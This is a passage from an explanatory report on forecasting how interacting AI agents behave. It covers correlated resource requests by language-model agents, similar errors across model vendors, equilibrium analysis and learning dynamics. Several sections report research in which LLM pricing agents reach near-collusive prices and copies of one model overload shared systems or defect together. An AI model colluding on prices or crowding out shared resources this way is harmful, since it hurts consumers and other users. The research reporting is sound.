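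Mori and Johnson had language-model agents play a version of this game. In each round, three or four agents independently decide whether to request one unit from a system with a capacity of one or two. An agent earns 1 point if it requests a unit and total requests stay within capacity, or if it stays out and they exceed capacity. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents know the capacity and the number of players, see the total requests in each of the last 5 to 10 rounds, and have instructions to maximise their own score. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them that the other players are language models.

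The researchers made 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in all. For comparison, they calculated how often the system would be overloaded if each agent requested a unit at random with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the capacity and $N$ is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. Three such agents sharing one unit overload the system in 25.9% of rounds, and four agents sharing two units do so in 31.25%. In the four-agent game, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%.

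Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason alike and therefore make their requests together. But correlation alone can't produce the 72.5% overload rate, and the agents may simply have asked too often. An overload takes at least three requests, so the four agents must have made at least 2.2 requests per round on average, which is above the capacity of 2. Four independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each requested a unit 74% of the time, and would reproduce the smaller models' result if each did so 64% of the time.

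Mori and Johnson's correlation measurements fit this explanation. Their index of independence for three agents runs from 1, for identical sequences of choices, to 3, for uncorrelated ones. A group with optimistic personality prompts scored 2.98 while overloading the system in 89% of rounds, and a control group that flipped coins scored only 2.80. Mori and Johnson warn that the index is not very informative for agents that nearly always request a unit, because their choices hardly vary.

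The scoring rule also rewards frequent requests. In the Nash equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests a unit 65% of the time and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this equilibrium. They did badly by a power grid operator's standards, but not clearly badly at the task in their prompts. Mori and Johnson themselves show that with three agents and one unit, the expected number of winners is highest when each agent flips a coin, which overloads the system half the time.

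They are also cautious about the comparison between larger and smaller models. The runs differed in group size, capacity, personality prompts and the method of adding randomness, all at once, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the two rates. The prompts alone can make a huge difference. When three larger-model agents shared one unit and all had the same personality, the overload rate was:

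- 25% for agents told that they were cautious and preferred to avoid crowds
- 70% for contrarians, told to do the opposite of most people
- 81% for trend-followers, told that patterns repeat
- 89% for optimists.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. The paper sorts its agents into three behavioural types. It puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model runs with four players into one type, whose members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% comes from those same runs, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds, so the 72.5% and the 21% can't both be right.

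The effect of correlation is also hard to detect in such small groups. With four agents, $\rho=0.1$ raises the standard deviation of demand by only 14%, compared with 230% for 100 agents. The experiment is decent evidence that language models can request too much of a shared resource, but it doesn't establish that they do so because they are alike.

### Identical choices by copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has more direct evidence of similarity, from experiments with groups of Claude models. In one, agents on the same model started writing a computer game together at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and give it any name. Of 30 agents, 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would both have chosen that name 35% of the time.

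Being able to communicate didn't always stop the agents from making the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to each other and divided up the projects. Agents with similar projects also failed in similar ways. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects, the agents were also able to communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once.

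The most extreme result came from agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

The branch names are the clearest evidence, because no agent gained anything by picking the same name as another. The job queue is less clear, since an agent that asks more often than the rest probably gets more of its jobs through, so agents from unrelated companies might also have competed to ask most often. Anthropic also reports the job queue figure from a single run. None of these experiments included a human comparison group, though Anthropic expects people to vary more.

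Similar agents don't always hurt each other. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, they matched each other's prices instead of competing. A forecaster most needs to know whether a change reaches one copy or all of them. An update that helps in a trial on some copies can hurt once all of them have it, as in the A/B test of bidding software.

### Do different vendors' models differ enough?

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. This is reasonable, but different contexts make agents act differently only if they affect the decision. Two bidding agents with different customers and memories may still react the same way to the same public price.

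The evidence on vendors is better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Agreement on correct answers would reveal little, since any two good models agree on those. The study used 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

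Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models. Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models alike. On HELM, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and only about 2 points more if the companies are the same. It predicts 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, where the models are open and often build on one another, a shared company and a shared base architecture together matter more than accuracy, adding 14 points while higher accuracy adds 5.

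Companies that compete for the same resource will tend to choose the most accurate models, so the HELM result is a problem for anyone who relies on a mixture of vendors. Kim and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Goel and others that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

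However, an agreement rate of 60% does not mean that bids have a correlation of 0.6. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and a shared misconception about chemistry is little help in predicting when two agents will ask for computing power. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to the problem, because its models choose among people who compete for places. Each simulated firm uses a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If all firms use the same model, the same 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms use a random mixture of models from five companies, about 20% of applicants get none. If the 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% would get none.

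Mixing vendors therefore removed much of the overlap in this simulation. Some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuitable applicants whom any sensible firm would reject, so the comparison with 0.3% may overstate the effect of similarity between models. All the hiring models date from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies measured how often different vendors' agents request a resource at the same moment, the correlation needed for the variance formula.

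### Making the agents choose at random

If near-copies cause trouble by acting together, an operator can add randomness that they don't share. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model set the probability of a request and using a random-number generator to make the final decision. Each agent needs its own random numbers, since copies with the same seed would draw the same ones. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, is less reliable because the model can phrase its reasoning differently every time and still reach the same decision.

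In some runs, Mori and Johnson instead reversed each agent's final decision with 15% probability. For agents that request a unit half the time, this multiplies the correlation by $(1-2\times0.15)^2=0.49$. With 100 agents and $\rho=0.1$, the standard deviation of demand would fall from 16.5 to 12.1, a modest improvement given that 15% of decisions are reversed.

Full randomisation removes the correlation, but someone still has to choose the probability. If 100 agents share 60 units and each requests one with probability 0.6, average demand matches capacity and the system overloads in 46% of rounds, usually by only a few units. A probability of 0.5 reduces this to 1.8% but leaves about 10 units unused on average. There would then almost always be room for one more request, so each agent would gain by ignoring the rule. The resource's owner could charge more when it expects high demand, as in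 the model of Polenakis and colleagues. But near-copies that see the same price may withdraw together, like the household appliances that Trivedi and colleagues describe.

A regulator can instead require the randomness to be built into the equipment, as Britain does with electric-car chargers. Chargers can behave alike even without a language model, because thousands of them may be waiting for the same cheap tariff to begin at midnight. BEAMA, a trade body for electrical equipment manufacturers, says the random delays are meant to stop all charge points from starting at the same time and straining the local energy system. It also wants the government to keep the delays as short as possible.

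Regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires a charger to wait for a new random delay of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second, whenever it is about to start charging or change its charging rate. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The owner can cancel the delay. It also doesn't apply if the charger is providing certain demand-response services, where it changes its consumption to help the grid, or if an equivalent random delay has already been applied.

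The 2021 regulations cover chargers for private use at homes and workplaces. They took effect on 30 June 2022 in England, Wales and Scotland, but not in Northern Ireland. In its consultation on the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the UK government said it would revoke them six months after making new ones, and expected the change for chargers in the last quarter of 2026. The new rules would keep a delay of up to 10 minutes where there is "a risk of herding". The UK government's *Consultation draft energy smart appliances regulations 2026* would extend this requirement to heat pumps, other electric heating and home batteries. In June 2026, the UK government's *Regulations*, a guide for sellers of charge points, still listed the 2021 regulations as the legal basis.

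The delay makes the start of charging much easier to forecast. Suppose that 10,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, are set to start at midnight. Without a delay, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. If the delays are spread evenly over 10 minutes, demand rises by about 7 megawatts a minute. After five minutes the increase averages 35 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.35 megawatts, because the delays are independent and average out. But by ten past midnight all the chargers are on and demand is up by the full 70 megawatts, so the delay does not reduce the peak.

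## Equilibrium models of a few identifiable systems

A random delay works for 10,000 chargers because nobody needs to know what any one of them is doing. When two or three companies' systems bid for the same capacity, each one affects the outcome, and an analyst can model them individually. The usual forecast is a Nash equilibrium.

### What the analyst has to supply

| Input | In the shared-capacity game | Where it comes from for a deployed system |
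|---|---|---|
| Players | Agents 1 and 2 | Market registers, customer lists, distinct patterns in the logs |
| Actions | Any bid above zero, or no bid | The market's rules and technical documentation |
| Information | The price, and perhaps the individual bids | What the market publishes and what each agent keeps in memory |
| Payoffs | Value of the capacity won, minus the bid | The operator's own accounts, and guesses about everyone else |

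Modellers must also choose who the players are. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model companies as the players, whose actions are their choices of model, prompt and tools. In *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), the players are the language models that advise a population. The paper proves that, for games played once, this gives exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. The choice of players matters more when play continues over time, because an agent may change its bid every hour while its operator changes the prompt once a month.

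### The equilibrium bid

If the other agents bid a total of $B$, agent $i$'s best bid satisfies $VB/(x_i+B)^2=1$, as in the calculation with a frozen rival. Now suppose that all $N$ agents value a full unit at $V$ and make the same bid $x$. Then $B=(N-1)x$, the bids add up to $Nx$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{V(N-1)x}{(Nx)^2}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{V(N-1)}{N^2}.$$

Each agent gets $1/N$ of the capacity and earns $V/N-x=V/N^2$. For two agents with $V=2$, the bid is 0.5, the price is 1.00 and each agent earns 0.50. A single round has no other equilibrium. Agent 1's condition holds only if agent 2 bids $X^2/2$, where $X$ is the price, and agent 2's condition holds only if agent 1 bids the same amount, so the bids must be equal.

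This forecast needs no data on how agent 2 has reacted in the past, but it rules out the logged bids of 0.1.

### Why repetition weakens the prediction

The agents meet in many rounds, so agent 2 can base its next bid on agent 1's last one. Suppose each agent bids 0.1 as long as the other does, and switches permanently to 0.5 if the other ever bids more. While both bid 0.1, each earns 0.90 a round. If agent 1 decides to bid more, its best bid is 0.347, which earns it 1.21 in that round. After that, both bid 0.5 and agent 1 earns 0.50 a round.

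Let $\gamma$ be the weight that agent 1 gives to the next round compared with the current one. This weight falls if agent 1 is impatient or if the agents may not meet again. Keeping to 0.1 is at least as good as breaking the pattern if

$$\frac{0.90}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ 1.206+\frac{0.50\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\ \ge\ \frac{1.206-0.900}{1.206-0.500}\approx0.43.$$

The threat is also credible, because bidding 0.5 is a best response when the other agent bids 0.5. So if $\gamma$ is at least 0.43, the same game has one equilibrium with a price of 0.2 and another with a price of 1.00.

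The game has many more equilibria in between. For any common bid $b$ up to 0.5, the required weight on the next round is $2(1-\sqrt{2b})/(3-\sqrt{2b})$, which approaches two thirds as $b$ goes to zero. So if the agents give the next round a weight of more than two thirds, any price above 0 and up to 1 is possible in equilibrium. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. With more elaborate threats, even higher prices are possible.

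Slow reactions make restraint harder to sustain. If agent 2 takes $k$ rounds to respond, agent 1 earns 1.21 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes $\gamma^k\ge0.43$. If rounds are hourly and agent 2 takes a day to react, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.97. An analyst therefore needs to know how quickly agent 2's operator notices a change, which the one-round calculation didn't require.

In theory, the low-price equilibrium disappears if the agents know which round is last. Neither agent can retaliate against a high bid in the last round, so both bid 0.5. Their bids in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they bid 0.5 in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

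### Choosing among several equilibria

Games can have several equilibria even when played only once. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies choose a format for their negotiating agents. Company 1 prefers ordinary language and company 2 prefers structured messages, but both do worse if their formats differ.

| | Company 2: language | Company 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
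| Company 1: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

It is an equilibrium for both companies to choose language, or for both to choose structured messages. In a third equilibrium, each company chooses its own favourite with probability 7/12, so they end up with different formats 51% of the time and each earns less than 1 on average.

The equilibrium conditions don't determine which of these outcomes will happen, so the analyst needs another way to choose. The most obvious is to look at past behaviour, since companies that already use structured messages have no reason to switch alone. Another is to assume that the players adjust their policies over time and occasionally make mistakes, and to find the outcomes that this process produces most of the time. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), notes that this gives a unique answer that is practical to compute.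 But the answer depends on the assumed adjustment rule, and real systems may adjust differently.

A shared signal can also coordinate the companies. Suppose a platform tosses a coin and recommends language to both or structured messages to both. If company 1 is told to use language, it knows that company 2 has the same recommendation, so it earns 5 by complying and −2 otherwise. Complying is also best in the other three cases, and each company earns 4 on average. This is a *correlated equilibrium*. In general, if $p(a)$ is the probability that the signal recommends the combination of actions $a$, nobody may gain by replacing a recommended action $a_i$ with another action $a_i'$:

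$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, as a special case in which the recommendations are independent. Correlated equilibria are therefore at least as numerous, and a forecast that allows them rules out less.

But they are much easier to compute, because the conditions are linear in $p$. Standard software can solve them in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for every game, even when there are only two players.

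The payoff table can also be too big. Ten systems with ten possible policies each have ten billion combinations. If the systems are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which leaves 92,378. Checking a proposed equilibrium requires only the proposed combination and the 90 others in which one system changes its policy. Finding an exact equilibrium can require the entire table. Wellman and colleagues also describe a quick method that finds an approximate equilibrium for two players with 100 policies each from 199 of the 10,000 combinations, but either player might still gain up to half the range of possible payoffs by changing policy.

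### Estimating the game by simulation

For most deployed systems nobody can write down a payoff formula like the one for the shared-capacity game. But an analyst who has a simulator of the market can estimate the payoffs. Researchers have done this for over twenty years under the name *empirical game-theoretic analysis*:

1. Choose a few candidate policies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination many times.
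3. Put the average payoffs in a table.
4. Find an equilibrium of the table.
5. Search for a policy outside the table that does better against that equilibrium. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Take three policies for ten rounds of the shared-capacity game. Low always bids 0.1 and High always bids 0.5. Guarded bids 0.1 until the other agent bids more, then bids 0.5 for the remaining rounds. With perfectly accurate simulations, agent 1's average payoff per round is:

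| Agent 1's policy | Against Low | Against High | Against Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| High | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Guarded | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The only equilibria in which neither agent randomises are both playing High and both playing Guarded. If the analyst hadn't thought of Guarded, only the High equilibrium would remain, and the forecast price would be 1.00, with no sign that 0.2 was possible.

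Sampling error can remove the other equilibrium, in which both agents play High. Against High, High earns only 0.027 more than Guarded before rounding. Suppose an agent's average payoff in a ten-round match varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 simulations for each entry, there is about a 20% chance that Guarded looks better and the table wrongly omits this equilibrium. With 200 simulations, the chance is below 1%. The small difference also helps show which equilibrium is more likely, because an agent choosing between High and Guarded does better with Guarded if it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the other agent is Guarded.

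Noise can also create false equilibria. In 100 randomly generated auction games with three bidders and three bidding strategies, Wellman and colleagues found that many of the apparent equilibria were false at 100 simulations per strategy combination. The number fell steadily as they increased the simulations to 1,000. To check a result's reliability, an analyst can resample the simulated payoffs with replacement, rebuild the table many times and calculate how much a player could gain by leaving the proposed equilibrium in each version. In one small auction with 20 simulations per entry, the average gain across the resampled tables was 0.24, while the true gain was 0.01. A general statistical bound guaranteed only that each payoff was within about 5.6 of its true value, which was too loose to be useful for that game.

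Adding missing policies in step 5 completely changes the forecast for the ten-round game. The best response to Guarded is to bid 0.1 for nine rounds and 0.347 in the last, which earns 0.93 per round. Once the analyst adds this policy, Guarded against Guarded is no longer an equilibrium. The best response to the new policy is to raise the bid in round nine, and each repetition of the step moves the first high bid one round earlier. An analyst who stopped after three additions would still forecast low bids for the first seven rounds. This sequence wouldn't start if the agents didn't know when the game would end.

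Adding a policy doesn't necessarily bring the forecast closer to the truth. The survey includes a game with four strategies, which the analyst adds one at a time. The gain from leaving the proposed equilibrium rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and drops to zero only when the analyst adds the last strategy.

In complicated games, analysts often use *policy-space response oracles*, a method that searches for the new policy with reinforcement learning. Training against the exact equilibrium of the current table can produce a policy that does well only against the opponents in that equilibrium, so many versions of the method train against a wider mixture. According to the survey, nobody yet knows which mixture works best for a given game.

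### Tables of language-model policies

For language-model agents, the candidate policies can be prompts, histories or whole models. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, built a table for two agents that set prices in a simulated market. The agents ran on GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each policy combined an instruction, such as to try to predict the other agent's strategy, with a record of earlier rounds against some opponent. The researchers simulated matches among six policies, with four possible prices, and evaluated them after 50 rounds.

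The paper reports two equilibria without randomisation. In one, both agents were told to predict and respond to their opponent, and were given a history of playing against tit-for-tat, a policy that copies the other player's last move. In the other, both agents had no strategic instruction and a history of playing against a learning algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. Profits were close to the joint maximum in both equilibria. Against a mixture of these two policies, switching to any of the other four reduced profit by at least 0.047 in the paper's units, several times the margin of error, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the loss.

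A missing policy is a more serious concern. Luo and co-authors put only six of their 24 combinations of model, history and instruction in the table, and an operator could write many other prompts. Adding even one policy can change the equilibrium. Another of their tables contained only variants of UCB, a learning algorithm that favours prices that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. When they added one policy based on a different algorithm, Q-learning, it became part of the equilibrium, even though most other Q-learning policies beat it.

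Operators can also treat the choice of model as the policy. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) paired ten open-weight models in five simple games. It took about 150 runs per pairing before further runs stopped revealing more differences between models, whereas earlier work found that about five repetitions do much to stabilise scores on ordinary question-answering tests. Ten models make 55 pairings, counting each model against itself, so comparing them all this thoroughly requires over 8,000 runs per game. Even then, the models were nearly indistinguishable in one game, Colonel Blotto, with average scores between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100.

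### Testing with unfamiliar partners

An equilibrium describes systems whose policies are already adapted to one another, but a newly deployed system often meets others it has never encountered. Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, measures how trained agents perform in this situation. A developer trains a group of agents in a small simulated world. The test then places some of them among background agents not seen in training and records the average reward of the developer's agents. The developer's agents are the majority in some scenarios and visitors to an established group in others. A later version added more worlds and scenarios, and the Concordia contest in 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents in worlds described in text.

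The score is a reasonable forecast for partners like those in the test, in similar proportions. Against an equal mixture of Low, High and Guarded, the Guarded policy averages 0.76 and High averages 0.74. If half the partners are Low and the rest are split equally between High and Guarded, High averages 0.85 and Guarded 0.79. Neither score is a forecast of the outcome if other operators see the second result and all switch to High, in which case everyone earns 0.50.

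Luo and co-authors calculated each policy's average score against all policies and the loss from using it against the equilibrium mixture. In one table of Q-learning policies, a fast learner that started with optimistic expectations of cooperation had the highest average score, though its lead was within the margin of error. It was not part of the equilibrium because more cautious policies could exploit it. An operator who chose by average score alone might have deployed it just as rivals were learning to exploit it.

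A model's score depends on the game as much as on its partners. In Chicken, two players both do badly if neither yields. The smallest Granite model always yielded, and it had the highest average score in that game in the tests by Mammadli and colleagues. In Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce, it scored 26.0 and the largest Llama model scored 48.9. The result in Chicken also depends on the mixture of partners, since the best reply to a partner who always yields is not to yield.

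Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners reveals failures that training with familiar ones would hide, such as a convention that works only among copies of the same agent. Background agents may react within a match, but they don't usually retrain or get new prompts in response to the tested agent's behaviour, so a good score is weak evidence of how well that agent would handle slower adaptation.

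### Unknown payoffs and limited reasoning

Equilibrium calculations usually assume that the players know one another's payoffs. Luo and colleagues made this assumption about costs and acknowledged that real companies may be uncertain about them. An analyst can try to infer a rival's payoff from its bids by assuming that each bid was a best response. In the logged rounds of the shared-capacity game, this method underestimates how much agent 2 values capacity, because agent 2 was bidding with restraint. A bid of 0.1 is agent 2's best response to a bid of 0.1 only if it values a full unit at $0.2^2/0.1=0.4$, but its actual value is 2. With the inferred value, the equilibrium price would be 0.33 and agent 1 would expect to earn 1.39, compared with 1.00 and 0.50 at the true equilibrium.

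A *Bayesian* game replaces an unknown payoff with probabilities. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2 is equally likely to value a unit at 1 or 2, and agent 2 knows its own value. In equilibrium agent 1 bids 0.466, and agent 2 bids 0.217 if its value is 1 or 0.499 if it is 2. If agent 1 knew agent 2's value, it would bid 0.444 or 0.5, so the uncertainty hardly affects the forecast of its bid. But it leaves two quite different possible outcomes: a price of 0.68 with agent 1 earning 0.90, or a price of 0.97 with agent 1 earning 0.50. The agents themselves may guess more crudely. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, language models that didn't know their opponents' values consistently assumed those values matched their own.

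Textbook versions also assume *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the game and that the others are rational, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Reasoning only a few steps ahead matters more in some games than in others. The shared-capacity game needs very little common knowledge, because three steps of reasoning reach the equilibrium almost exactly. Starting from 0.1, the best responses calculated earlier were 0.347 and then 0.486, and the next one is 0.4999. In the El Farol Bar problem, by contrast, each step switches the answer between going and staying at home.

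The assumption that there is only one equilibrium is the easiest to check and often the first to fail. When the calculation finds several equilibria, the forecast should give the whole range of outcomes. In the repeated bidding game, that may mean any price from near zero to 1.

### Which outcomes can last

Even with such a wide range, equilibrium analysis can show which outcomes would give someone a reason to change. Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with invented payoffs for two companies whose agents bargain over a contract. Each company chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and company 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. With expensive models and no tool, they earn 3.91 and 4.23, but company 1 could earn 4.84 by switching to the cheap model. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, company 2 adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool,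 the equilibrium payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. A platform that has the payoffs roughly right can therefore predict that a ban would raise the companies' combined earnings and slightly reduce company 2's.

The analysis can also predict the direction of a change. If $N$ agents in the repeated shared-capacity game keep their bids close to zero by threatening to return to the one-round equilibrium, each must give the next round a weight of at least $N/(N+1)$. The minimum is 0.67 for two agents, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A cloud provider that opens its auction to more bidders can expect bidders to find it harder to keep prices low, even if it can't predict the price.

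When we say an outcome "can last", we also assume that somebody is looking for a better policy. Luo and co-authors found no credible threats among the pairs of policies they had trained together, although such pairs could keep prices high with little or no further adaptation. These prices may last a long time only because neither operator has tried a different policy, and the logged bids of 0.1 may be no more secure.

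## Whether adapting systems settle, and what pricing algorithms show

An equilibrium calculation doesn't show whether systems that start away from equilibrium will reach one, how long they will take, or which one they will reach if there are several. To predict that, an analyst needs an *update rule* for each system, which gives its next action as a function of what it has seen so far.

### Best replies in the shared-capacity game

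Under the simplest rule, each agent makes the bid that would have earned it the most against the others' latest bids. If the bids stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, but they may never stop.

Two agents in the shared-capacity game come very close to equilibrium in three steps from 0.1. To see what happens with $N$ agents, suppose that each moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way from its current bid to its best response, and that they all move at once. The best response to a total of $B$ from the others is $\sqrt{VB}-B$. At the equilibrium, where $B=V(N-1)^2/N^2$, its slope is

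$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac VB}-1=\frac{N}{2(N-1)}-1=-\frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}.$$

Now let every bid be too high by a small amount $d$. Each agent faces a total that is too high by $(N-1)d$, so its best response is $(N-2)d/2$ below the equilibrium bid. After moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way there, the agent's deviation is

$$d-\eta\left(d+\frac{N-2}{2}\,d\right)=\left(1-\frac{\eta N}{2}\right)d.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the common deviation by $1-\eta N/2$. Small deviations shrink if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta<4/N$. Differences between the agents' bids die out for any $\eta$ up to 1, so only the common deviation can fail to shrink.

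| Agents | Multiplier for full best replies ($\eta=1$) | Limit on $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | −0.5 | none |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.40 |
| 100 | −49 | 0.04 |

With three agents, full best replies overshoot the equilibrium, but the errors shrink. With five or more, the errors grow. Five agents with $V=2$ would each bid 0.32 in equilibrium. If they all start at 0.30 and make full best replies, their bids go to 0.35, 0.27, 0.38, 0.22, 0.45, 0.10, 0.49 and 0.01, then keep changing irregularly. A tiny change in the starting point soon matters too. The eleventh reply is 0.20 if the agents start at 0.30, but 0.04 if they start at 0.301. An analyst who forecast the equilibrium price of 1.60 would be wrong in almost every round, even though the agents' goals and the auction's rules exactly match the model's assumptions.

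This happens because the agents all correct the same error at the same time. If they take turns, each one responds to a total that already includes the earlier corrections, and small deviations die out for any number of agents. If a cloud provider's customers all use agents that rebid on the hour, prices may therefore swing wildly, while the same agents would settle if they rebid at scattered times.

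### No-regret learning and Q-learning

A no-regret learner, as in Farina and Perdomo's result on retraining, uses the whole history instead of the latest round. In a game, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(x,x_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(x_i^t,x_{-i}^t),$$

where $x_{-i}^t$ stands for what the others did in round $t$. The rule guarantees that average regret shrinks to zero whatever the others do. But the formula leaves the others' actions as they were, so regret is itself a fixed-background calculation. A bidder whose restraint keeps its rivals' bids low has high regret, because a higher bid would have earned more against the bids on record.

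If every agent learns this way, their play over time approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are like the correlated equilibria of the previous section, except that each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, a weaker condition that allows more outcomes.

In the shared-capacity game, having no regret still determines the agents' average bids. A fixed bid earns at least as much against fluctuating rivals as against their average, because its share $x/(x+B)$ is convex in $B$. The agents' joint payoff is $V-X$, so its average depends only on the average total bid. Together, these facts imply that if no agent has regret of more than $\epsilon$ per round, the average bids are close to a Nash equilibrium: if every agent bid its average, none could gain more than $N\epsilon$ by changing its bid. Two no-regret bidders with $V=2$ will average 0.5 each,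 though their individual bids may keep moving, and the restrained bids of 0.1 can't last.

The guarantee is weaker when sellers of identical goods compete on price and the cheapest takes the whole market. According to Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, the average price among $M$ no-regret sellers can be as high as $M/e^{M-1}$ if costs are zero and the highest allowed price is 1. That is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

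A stronger kind of learner also has no *swap regret*, meaning that it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rules out high prices in the same market. Each seller then earns at most the margin of one step on the price grid.

*Q-learning* is more ambitious, because it tries to account for the future. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

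$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes another to explore. If the state includes the rivals' last prices, the program can learn that a price cut today leads to lower prices tomorrow.

For a single learner in a Markov decision process, Q-learning finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces $\alpha$ at a suitable rate. This guarantee fails with several learners because each one's environment changes as the others learn. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, studied a simplified version without states, in which agents choose better actions more often. When one agent's gain was another's loss, play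 converged with very little exploration, but agents needed to explore more as the game moved away from that case. More exploration also moves the point where play settles further from the Nash equilibrium. Whether play settled depended on how many neighbours each agent interacted with, not on the total number of agents.

### Limits on convergence and prediction

The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a large class of adjustment rules can't always reach equilibrium. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that depends on current but not past behaviour leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

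Companies that don't know each other's profits can use only uncoupled rules, so the result is relevant to most markets. The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some game, but not that it fails in any particular game. Cautious best replies, for example, are uncoupled and settle in the shared-capacity game. The theorem also doesn't rule out convergence by rules that search at random, or convergence to correlated equilibria.

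Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever method they use to learn from observed actions. Their players are in a game like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. The predicted probabilities therefore remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The theorem applies to players inside the game. An outside analyst who knows the payoffs and can run the players' software has information that they lack.

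*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examined how often learning fails to settle, using randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. The players' learning rule, which economists have fitted to human behaviour in experiments, is closely related to simplified Q-learning. Galla and Farmer varied how quickly the players forgot the past and how closely one player's gains matched the other's losses.

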